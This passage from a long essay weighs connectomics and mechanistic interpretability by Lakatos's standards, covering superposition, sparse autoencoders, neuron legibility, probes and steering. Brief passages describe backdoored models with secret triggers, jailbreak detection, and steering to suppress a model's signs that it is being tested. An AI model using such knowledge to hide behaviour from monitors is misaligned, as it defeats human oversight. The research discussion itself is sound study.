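- **Shared patterns.** A method that reduces all the activity to a few patterns found the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

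Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure in the chip but not how it works. They knew every connection and could record the state of every transistor, so the problem can't have been a lack of data.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from microprocessors, but argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. Brains have many kinds of cell, work in parallel, and evolved, while a small team designed the chip. Brain regions might be more specialized than regions of the chip, which could help explain the methods' poor results on the chip. Jonas and Kording doubt this, because careful studies have found very varied responses within single brain regions.

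A better reply is that they ran poor experiments. A good neuroscientist tries to isolate one function, but they studied whole games, mostly during startup. They concede that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They answer, correctly, that isolating one function in a brain is extremely hard. But this means their result counts most against analyzing large recordings without a hypothesis, and less against work like that of Shiu and colleagues, who started with a particular pathway and tested each prediction in living flies.

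The methods got several things right, including the clock, but they also produced misleading findings, and only someone who already knew the chip's design could tell which were which. The test would be more useful with a score, such as the share of the chip's modules that a method identifies correctly and the number it reports that don't exist. Without a score, the result depends on the researchers' judgment of what counts as understanding.

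The chip's connectome was still extremely valuable, and Jonas and Kording say they could not have done the study without it. It made near-perfect simulation possible because engineers already knew what a transistor does with its inputs. Nobody has comparable knowledge of neurons. Even with it, neuroscientists might be able to predict a brain's activity without being able to explain it, much as meteorologists can now forecast a storm with a learned model. (Interpretability researchers face a similar problem.)

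### When "we need more data" is a sign of decline

A connectome is infrastructure, so its makers can reasonably say that its value will come later. The worm's connectome shows how long that can take. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that a major gap in the wiring data for the nerve cord had remained 25 years after the original map. It describes wiring as probably necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system. *Light, heat, action* (2015) states more firmly that, after 30 years, the worm's connectome was insufficient to explain its behavior.

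A funder would have been wrong to call the worm map a failure for not yielding accurate predictions of behavior within ten years. Researchers used the map to work out how particular circuits turn sensation into movement. Infrastructure can also be valuable because it lets researchers find exactly where a theory fails. Biologists already knew that neurons also signal outside their synapses, but Randi and colleagues needed the map to show that such signals can activate other neurons within seconds, because without it nobody would know which pairs of neurons lack a connection.

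Download and citation counts are a weak measure of this value, since the video-game flies would raise them too. A better measure is how many results depend on the map being correct. Shiu and colleagues' main result clearly depends on it, because the result disappeared when they shuffled the connections.

The call for more data is harder to judge, because neuroscience often does need more data. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models are severely short of data and that nobody knows which biological details matter. The candidates they list include hormones, supporting cells called glia, and direct electrical connections. With so many details missing, modelers could blame any failed prediction on one of them, as they could in earlier efforts such as Europe's Human Brain Project.

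The request for more data is healthy if researchers name the missing quantity and say which prediction it will improve. The neuropeptide work meets this standard. The worm's wiring map was nearly complete, so more wiring data would not have helped much. Randi and colleagues measured something different and showed that it explained part of the error. Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a sensible order of work: collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, and find out which details matter before paying for the same work in mammals. That plan can fail, because a worm may remain unpredictable even when researchers have measured nearly everything in it, and a larger map of the same kind would then be hard to justify.

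A request for more data is a sign of decline when earlier data of the same kind failed to improve predictions, or when researchers always promise that the benefit will come with the next, larger brain. Another sign is that researchers report the number of neurons mapped and the cost per neuron when asked what they have learned about function. Carnap's program drifted in a similar way.

Connectomics does not fit that description now. In flies it is progressing, because researchers have used the wiring to make novel predictions and have confirmed several of them. In worms, the claim that wiring alone determines activity has done badly, and the most productive response has been to measure other signals. In mammals, the approach is mostly untested. The mouse cortex map contains both wiring and activity from the same tissue, so researchers can already check whether the wiring predicts that activity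 better than a simple baseline. They should run this test before anyone cites the map's size to justify spending billions of dollars on the rest of the brain.

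## Interpretability: what its core assumptions predicted

Interpretability researchers can record and alter every part of a network, so they have less excuse for failed predictions than neuroscientists do.

A neuron in a neural network is a unit that outputs one number, its activation. In the simplest design, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and replaces a negative total with zero:

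activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training adjusts the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) and the offset (b) until the whole network does its task well. Nobody decides what a particular neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

### The program in 2020

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues, is the best source for the hard core of mechanistic interpretability. It studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and it predates the main revisions, so its authors could not have chosen their claims to suit the later results. The four entries could read as follows:

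1. Hard core: networks contain features that people can understand, such as a curve or a car wheel. Weights join these features into circuits that people can also understand. Similar features and circuits recur in different networks.
2. Protective belt: assumptions about where the features are (in single neurons or in combinations of them), how many there are, and which tools can find them.
3. Rivals: testing a network's behavior without looking inside, and "top-down" methods that study patterns across many neurons at once. The baseline depends on the task. For detecting harmful requests, it might be a simple classifier trained on labeled examples.
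4. Purpose: explanation. Many of the field's funders also want intervention, meaning that they hope to find and correct dangerous behavior.

*Zoom In* describes a circuit in which a neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favor windows at the top of the image and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who understands this circuit should be able to predict what will happen if they edit the weights, so claims about circuits can be tested and found false.

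The claim that features recur was the most speculative, and its record is mixed. "Induction heads" are components that continue a repeated sequence by finding where the current word last appeared and copying what came next. Researchers found them in small language models, and Olsson and colleagues (2022) then found them in many larger ones, as the claim predicts. But *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) compared models that differed only in their random starting values, and found that just 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. *Zoom In* did not specify how much recurrence would be too little, so both results are compatible with the claim.

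*Zoom In* also reported a serious problem. Some neurons were **polysemantic**, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like this, either the hard core was wrong or the features were not in single neurons.

### Superposition

The main response was the hypothesis of **superposition**, that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. A small example shows how this can work. Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

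- Cat = (1, 0)
- Car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- Bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron detects a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only "cat" is present, the totals are 1 for cat and −0.5 for the other two, and replacing the negative totals with zero gives exactly the right answer. If "cat" and "car" are both present, each comes out at 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts are sparse, meaning few are present at once. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron is involved in all three concepts.

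Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress a list of numbers, called features, through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When most of the features were usually zero, the networks represented more of them than the layer had dimensions, for instance by arranging five as a pentagon in two dimensions. When the features were seldom zero, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest.

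This was theoretical progress in Lakatos's sense, since the hypothesis predicted when packing would occur, and it did occur under those conditions. But the evidence came from networks whose features the researchers had defined themselves, so it showed that networks can use superposition but left open whether large ones do.

Polysemantic neurons do not settle that question either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways they could arise other than superposition. In one, a network has no more features than neurons, but the features lie along combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Many researchers nevertheless came to treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, which made it harder to question superposition as the explanation.

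### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, a tool that looks for a large number of sparse features should find ones that people can understand. Researchers built **sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** to do this. An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of the first:

1. Record a list of activations, x, from one layer of the model.
2. Compute the strength of each feature in a large dictionary: f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ). The dictionary usually has many more features than x has numbers.
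3. Rebuild the activations from those strengths: x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.
4. Adjust the weights and offsets to reduce the loss, then repeat with more data.

The standard loss function is:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, so each activation is easier to describe, but the reconstruction is less accurate.

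Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) applied an SAE to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. A human rater scored, out of 14, how well a simple description fitted each neuron or feature. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted up to 34 million features. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

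These results confirmed a novel prediction, because the older view gave no particular reason to expect a large dictionary to contain clean features. They support the hard core better than they support superposition, because an SAE could also find clean features in a network with no more features than neurons, as long as the features lay along combinations of neurons.

### Repairs to the tool

Much of the later work on SAEs dealt with side effects of the loss function. One is that the penalty makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with true strength a, the strength f that minimizes (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the SAE's estimate is 0.9. Researchers fixed this with designs that compute separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is (gated SAEs), set strengths below a threshold to zero (JumpReLU), or keep only the k strongest features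 (TopK).

Another side effect, feature absorption, is more troubling. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the word is "snake". If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, the penalty is 2λ. A single merged feature that points between them has strength √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ, and it rebuilds the activations just as well. Training therefore favors learning the merged feature and leaving "starts with S" silent on "snake". A researcher who labeled the silent feature "starts with S" would be wrong about some words and would not know which. Keeping only the k strongest features does not solve this, because the merged feature takes up one of the k places instead of two.

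Researchers also changed what the tool was meant to reproduce. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, and a crosscoder reads several layers together. A June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduces another version, the turn-averaged SAE. Others have stopped using dictionaries for some purposes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

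Most of these repairs improved the tool by its own measures, reconstruction error and sparsity, but predicted little about the networks. Some of the strongest criticism came from Google DeepMind researchers who had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they learned little about whether SAEs could give an understandable account of any activation. They found lower reconstruction error hard to interpret because nobody knew how low it had to be. They did make one definite prediction, that a classifier built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better because it was easier to interpret, but this turned out to be largely false.

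This period partly resembles Carnap's inductive logic as Lakatos described it, because researchers were solving problems that their own tool had created. But Nanda and colleagues still found SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and a better instrument can lead to better science later. A funder who counted papers between 2023 and 2025 would have seen rapid progress, even though the field produced far fewer new predictions.

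### Cammarata's argument about single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that people can understand most single neurons without a dictionary, but describes the piece as an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

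*Zoom In* showed a car feature in InceptionV1 apparently spreading into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read back out, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was also the only such circuit they ever showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. Cammarata now explains the neuron that responded to cats and cars as a detector of a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That explanation could have been invented to fit, since almost any two pictures have some shape in common. It would be more convincing if the neuron also responded to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars.

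The retraining experiments are better evidence. In the original InceptionV1, Cammarata found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to understand. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks the neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, and in larger ones they divided into specific cars. Superposition implies instead that a network short of neurons should combine *unrelated* concepts, because these rarely occur together and so rarely interfere.

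This test can distinguish the two hypotheses, which few of the repairs to SAEs could do. However, Cammarata both proposed the hypothesis and reported the result, and "easy to understand" is a matter of judgment. In a stronger version, outside raters who do not know each network's size would judge whether the things a neuron responds to are related.

For language models, the essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in many current models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A model of this size has over a million neurons, so even 2% is tens of thousands. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous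 measure. The models and tools have both changed since then, so comparing the two figures does not show how much the neurons have changed.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An ingenious researcher could connect almost any two responses by such a chain, so the hypothesis is testable only if someone observes each link appear during training or states beforehand which mixtures would be too arbitrary to count. Cammarata has done some of this observation by following the least legible neurons found in the original InceptionV1 as they developed.

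Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. For example, one neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, but its weak ones include sea voyages in general and steam engines.

### What the follow-up studies measured

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In January, they found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, which removed one of the main reasons to prefer a dictionary.

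In November, Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few groups of neurons ("experts"). They report three main results:

- **Few neurons matter at a time.** They set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero each time the model ran. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.
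- **Most neurons have one main role.** They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Short descriptions predict activity.** A second model read a description of a neuron and judged whether it would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, a model guessed a neuron's strong activations from its description, and the guesses undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, out of the damage that could be undone.

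Research agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is a demanding test, because the agents would probably have failed if the descriptions were vague or wrong.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, since random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron fires strongly on 1 passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, then out of 10,000 passages the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Only 16% of flagged passages would make the neuron fire. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

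An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), checked the claim about sparsity in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep for each token if the loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed still rises, because larger models have so many more of them.

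| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if one sentence could perfectly describe each neuron, a complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chose one word would take about 286,000 sentences. The work also qualifies Goodfire's headline figure, that the model kept 7.8% of its active neurons, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model kept about 18% under Goodfire's rule. With a better rule, it needed 12%.

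In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic. Every layer of a language model reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the **residual stream**. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, so it always pushes the stream along the same line. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to find which words a push makes more likely, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

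They addressed three standard objections to studying neurons. The first was that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They replied that a neuron contributed two such concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second was that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers. They replied that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They agreed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

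The 1% figure does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron can contribute different concepts in different contexts. In the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. This neuron mixes two unrelated subjects if judged by what makes it fire, but does one simple thing if judged by its output. Both descriptions are correct, so a reviewer who compares percentages from different studies should check whether each study judged neurons by what makes them fire or by their output.

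The results also depend on the J-lens, which is still being fixed. It averages over many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average.

### Objections, and who has an interest

Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by the essay. According to Newsroom America's summary of his comments to MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports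 that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone can know what each part of a system responds to without knowing how the parts produce its behavior, as with the transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor. Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of understanding. Cammarata has conceded that the good news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

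The choice of text is another weakness. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory's strength lies in predicting unfamiliar cases, and suggests trying the descriptions on nonsense, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. It also proposes a sensible baseline, that an explanation should tell researchers more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. The choice of text had already caused trouble in 2021. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to a different set of sentences.

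Goodfire also has money at stake. It is an interpretability company, and the technical paper's five authors all work there. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap did their work, has invested in Goodfire, according to *Goodfire the startup trying to decode how AI thinks*. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but a funder should give extra weight to replications by people with no stake in either company, such as inneratom-ai's promised study of 90% legibility.

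### A rival, a repair or a return

Whether Cammarata's hypothesis threatens the program depends on what the form lists as the hard core. *Zoom In* claimed that networks contain understandable features, but not that they hold more features than neurons. Superposition was an auxiliary hypothesis that protected the core from the problem of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata protects the same core by blaming architectural faults and weak tools instead. On this reading, the hypothesis is a repair, and it also returns to the pre-2022 practice of mostly studying neurons directly.

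To someone who funded SAEs, it looks more like a rival. Work on SAEs relied on the assumption that researchers must untangle a network before they can study it. If single neurons are already legible, a funder has much less reason to pay for a dictionary with millions of features.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which are in the language model's MLP layers, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, each camp was correct about a different part of the model, and SAEs trained on the residual stream would still be useful.

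Cammarata's revision is good by Lakatos's standard because it predicts how neurons should change as networks shrink, and its prediction differs from that of superposition. The evidence does not yet justify the confidence of the paper's title. The best evidence comes from a small image model, and the evidence from large language models is about what single neurons do, not whether anyone can combine thousands of neuron descriptions into an explanation of behavior.

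### Whether complex systems allow this kind of explanation

Some critics think neither neurons nor features will lead to such an explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that neural networks are complex systems, and that scientists do not explain complex systems part by part. Meteorologists do not track every molecule of air, and psychologists do not explain a decision by listing every neuron's contribution.

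Their most specific argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out a great deal of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same thing. What the explanation leaves out will tend to be the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

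They also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that seemed to perform one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a top-down method that finds and alters patterns across many neurons. (Hendrycks helped to develop it.)

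Potts gives the best short reply to the skeptics. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. He treats the skeptics' position as a call to find better methods.

The reply is right that difficulty does not prove impossibility, but it leaves out the fact that people designed the training procedure and the layout of the network, not the circuits that training produced. Engineers can explain a microprocessor briefly because its designers divided it into modules, each with its own job. Training is not guaranteed to produce such modules. Simon's question of whether a complex system divides into parts that researchers can study almost separately therefore applies to these networks too. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often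 behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that no layer is a module with its own job.

The compression argument is a convincing case against finding a short explanation for everything a model does. The counts from inneratom-ai support it, and so does the 2.9% rise in loss, because a small average rise can include large errors on a few unusual inputs. The argument is much weaker against explanations of particular behaviors. Meteorologists can identify what caused one storm without explaining the whole atmosphere, because they apply physical laws to parcels of air, a level between single molecules and the global climate. Interpretability researchers may need a similar intermediate level, but they don't yet know whether neurons, features or larger patterns will provide it.

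### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two of the largest employers in the field have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on **proxy tasks**, which stand in for a goal it cannot yet measure. Nanda and colleagues wrote that a nearly complete explanation of a network still felt far out of reach, but that they could not rule it out and did not think others should stop trying.

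Anthropic's change came a year later. In April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the company and the field had been trying for years to create something like a highly precise and accurate MRI scan for AI. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey described the team's historical aim as fully understanding how models work by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

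These announcements can be read as signs of decline. Researchers in the program promised to explain how networks work. After several years of well-funded effort, two leading teams stopped making that their main goal and chose one they could reach sooner. On this reading, success at the new goal would not count as progress toward the original one. Potts, who is sympathetic to the field, wrote in 2025 that he still had no success story to point to in AI safety.

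The new targets also look sensible. Unlike Carnap, these teams are moving away from problems their tools created and toward ones that matter to people outside the field. Lindsey mainly cites urgency rather than failure. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know why. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if complete explanation were going well. Only ten days earlier, Shone and Dunlap had reported that neurons were easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed.

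The Google DeepMind announcement is better evidence of trouble in the original program, because the team cited disappointing results as one reason for its decision and named a failed prediction. Neither announcement shows that the hard core is false. Companies choose research partly by how soon it will be useful to them, and a correct theory that needs twenty more years would look unattractive by that standard.

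The purpose entry on the reviewer's form therefore changes from explanation to detection and intervention. The new work needs its own form, with baselines suited to that purpose, and the features that researchers found in 2023 don't count as evidence of its progress. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* shows why the baselines matter. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

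The original program of explanation is not clearly degenerating. Superposition and the first SAEs led to new predictions that came true, although the repairs that followed produced few. The dispute about neurons has given researchers new predictions to test. But the program has not yet produced an account of a large model's circuits good enough to predict how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried, which *Zoom In* made it reasonable to hope for.

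## Do interpretability's tools beat simpler methods and pass controls?

Interpretability tools could be useful long before anyone can explain a whole network. Researchers already use them to spot harmful requests, change how a model behaves, and investigate why it did something. Simpler methods exist for most of these jobs, so we can check whether interpretability tools work better.

### Detecting harmful requests

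The failed prediction that helped change Google DeepMind's priorities came from a test of this kind. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Their baseline was a **linear probe**, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the request harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples. The other classifier worked the same way but used a few SAE features instead of the raw activations.

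The team had reason to expect the SAE version to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a linear probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and a classifier with a few meaningful features should be less able to. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Some test requests only looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

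The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

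SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a classifier could have used this to tell them apart. The team fixed the formatting before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They imitated someone choosing a classifier for practical use:

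1. Train five standard kinds of classifier on the activations, and others on SAE features.
2. For each task, pick the classifier that does best on validation data.
3. Score that classifier on test data.
4. Repeat without the SAE classifiers and compare the scores.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck. The researchers then tested conditions where they expected SAEs to help: as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels on up to half of the examples, and unfamiliar data. SAEs did not improve the average score in any of them.

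The procedure still picked SAE classifiers for up to 40 tasks in some conditions, so a less careful team could have published a long list of apparent successes. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they wanted SAEs to perform better, but promising early results kept disappearing once they built a strong baseline.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed what these tests show about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE separated a model's activity perfectly into concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them might not generalize better. On this view, the tests refute the general idea that using few concepts helps a classifier generalize. Neel Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He also said that many results, not just this one, had changed his team's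 mind.

Marks's point weakens the evidence against SAEs as a description of the network, but it matters little to a funder who wants a detector. Marks accepts that when an obvious method outside interpretability wins, people need interpretability less than they thought. He counts a linear probe as such a method if researchers use it only to classify.

He sees more value in cases where nobody can collect the right labels. For example, one model may output what it represents as true, and another may output what it predicts people will think is true. Both give the same answers whenever people are right, so examples that distinguish them are hard to find. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

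Results with neurons give some support to Marks's view. Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text using neurons they chose by reading descriptions of what makes each one fire and which words it promotes, so they needed no labeled examples. Trained classifiers usually did better and are the better choice when labels are available. Without labels, neurons may work better than a word list or a search for similar text. Asking a language model whether the text is harmful would be a tougher baseline, though it takes more compute.

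### Steering a model's behavior

Researchers steer a model by adding a fixed list of numbers, v, to its activations, x, while it runs:

new activations = x + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength. The list can come from an SAE feature, a neuron's output, or a comparison of the model's activity on two kinds of text. The obvious baseline is to ask the model for the desired behavior in the prompt.

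AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, made this comparison, using a language model to judge the results. Prompting worked much better than SAEs, and better than light retraining of the model. *Methodological disaster zone* describes SAEs as doing worse on AxBench than even simple baselines. One objection is that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters when comparing theories of the network, but a funder who wants control over models should count the advantage, because users have it too. Steering is more promising for changes that a prompt cannot reliably make, such as weakening a model's internal signs that someone is testing it.

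Shone and Dunlap found that steering models through their neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods. This is useful because the neurons needed no extra training. But prompting is a stronger baseline if it beats the trained methods.

Successful steering is also weaker evidence of what a direction means than it seems. If a direction v stood for one concept, a larger α should produce more of that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviors at four strengths. He also found two vectors that each steered well for their own task but produced an unrelated behavior when added together. So when a direction passes Hacking's test of intervention, researchers have found a way to control the model, but their label for the direction may still be wrong.

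Steering along random directions is a good control for steering experiments. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger, in 16 models. They steered along a direction based on an Anthropic method for detecting such models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. So a direction that helps detect a behavior may be useless for controlling it.

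### Placebo tests with random weights

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well short descriptions fit its features, as Anthropic did in 2023. They now usually have language models write and test the descriptions, much as Goodfire's researchers did for neurons. A high score seems to show that the SAE has found concepts the network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. They trained SAEs on both versions and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest, the trained network scored higher. The 2023 Anthropic work also found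 a difference in a one-layer network.

As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network random noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the main result may come from structure already in the text, where most words are rare and each has a fairly consistent meaning. A random network scrambles its input but may preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to find features such as "the word *river*".

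A feature that an SAE finds in a random network is really there, so the feature's description score is no evidence that training produced it, and researchers mostly want to know what training produced. In chess, however, earlier work found that SAEs did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this may be because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, appear less sparsely in the data than the concepts in language do.

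They also found a measure that does separate the two cases. It asks how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

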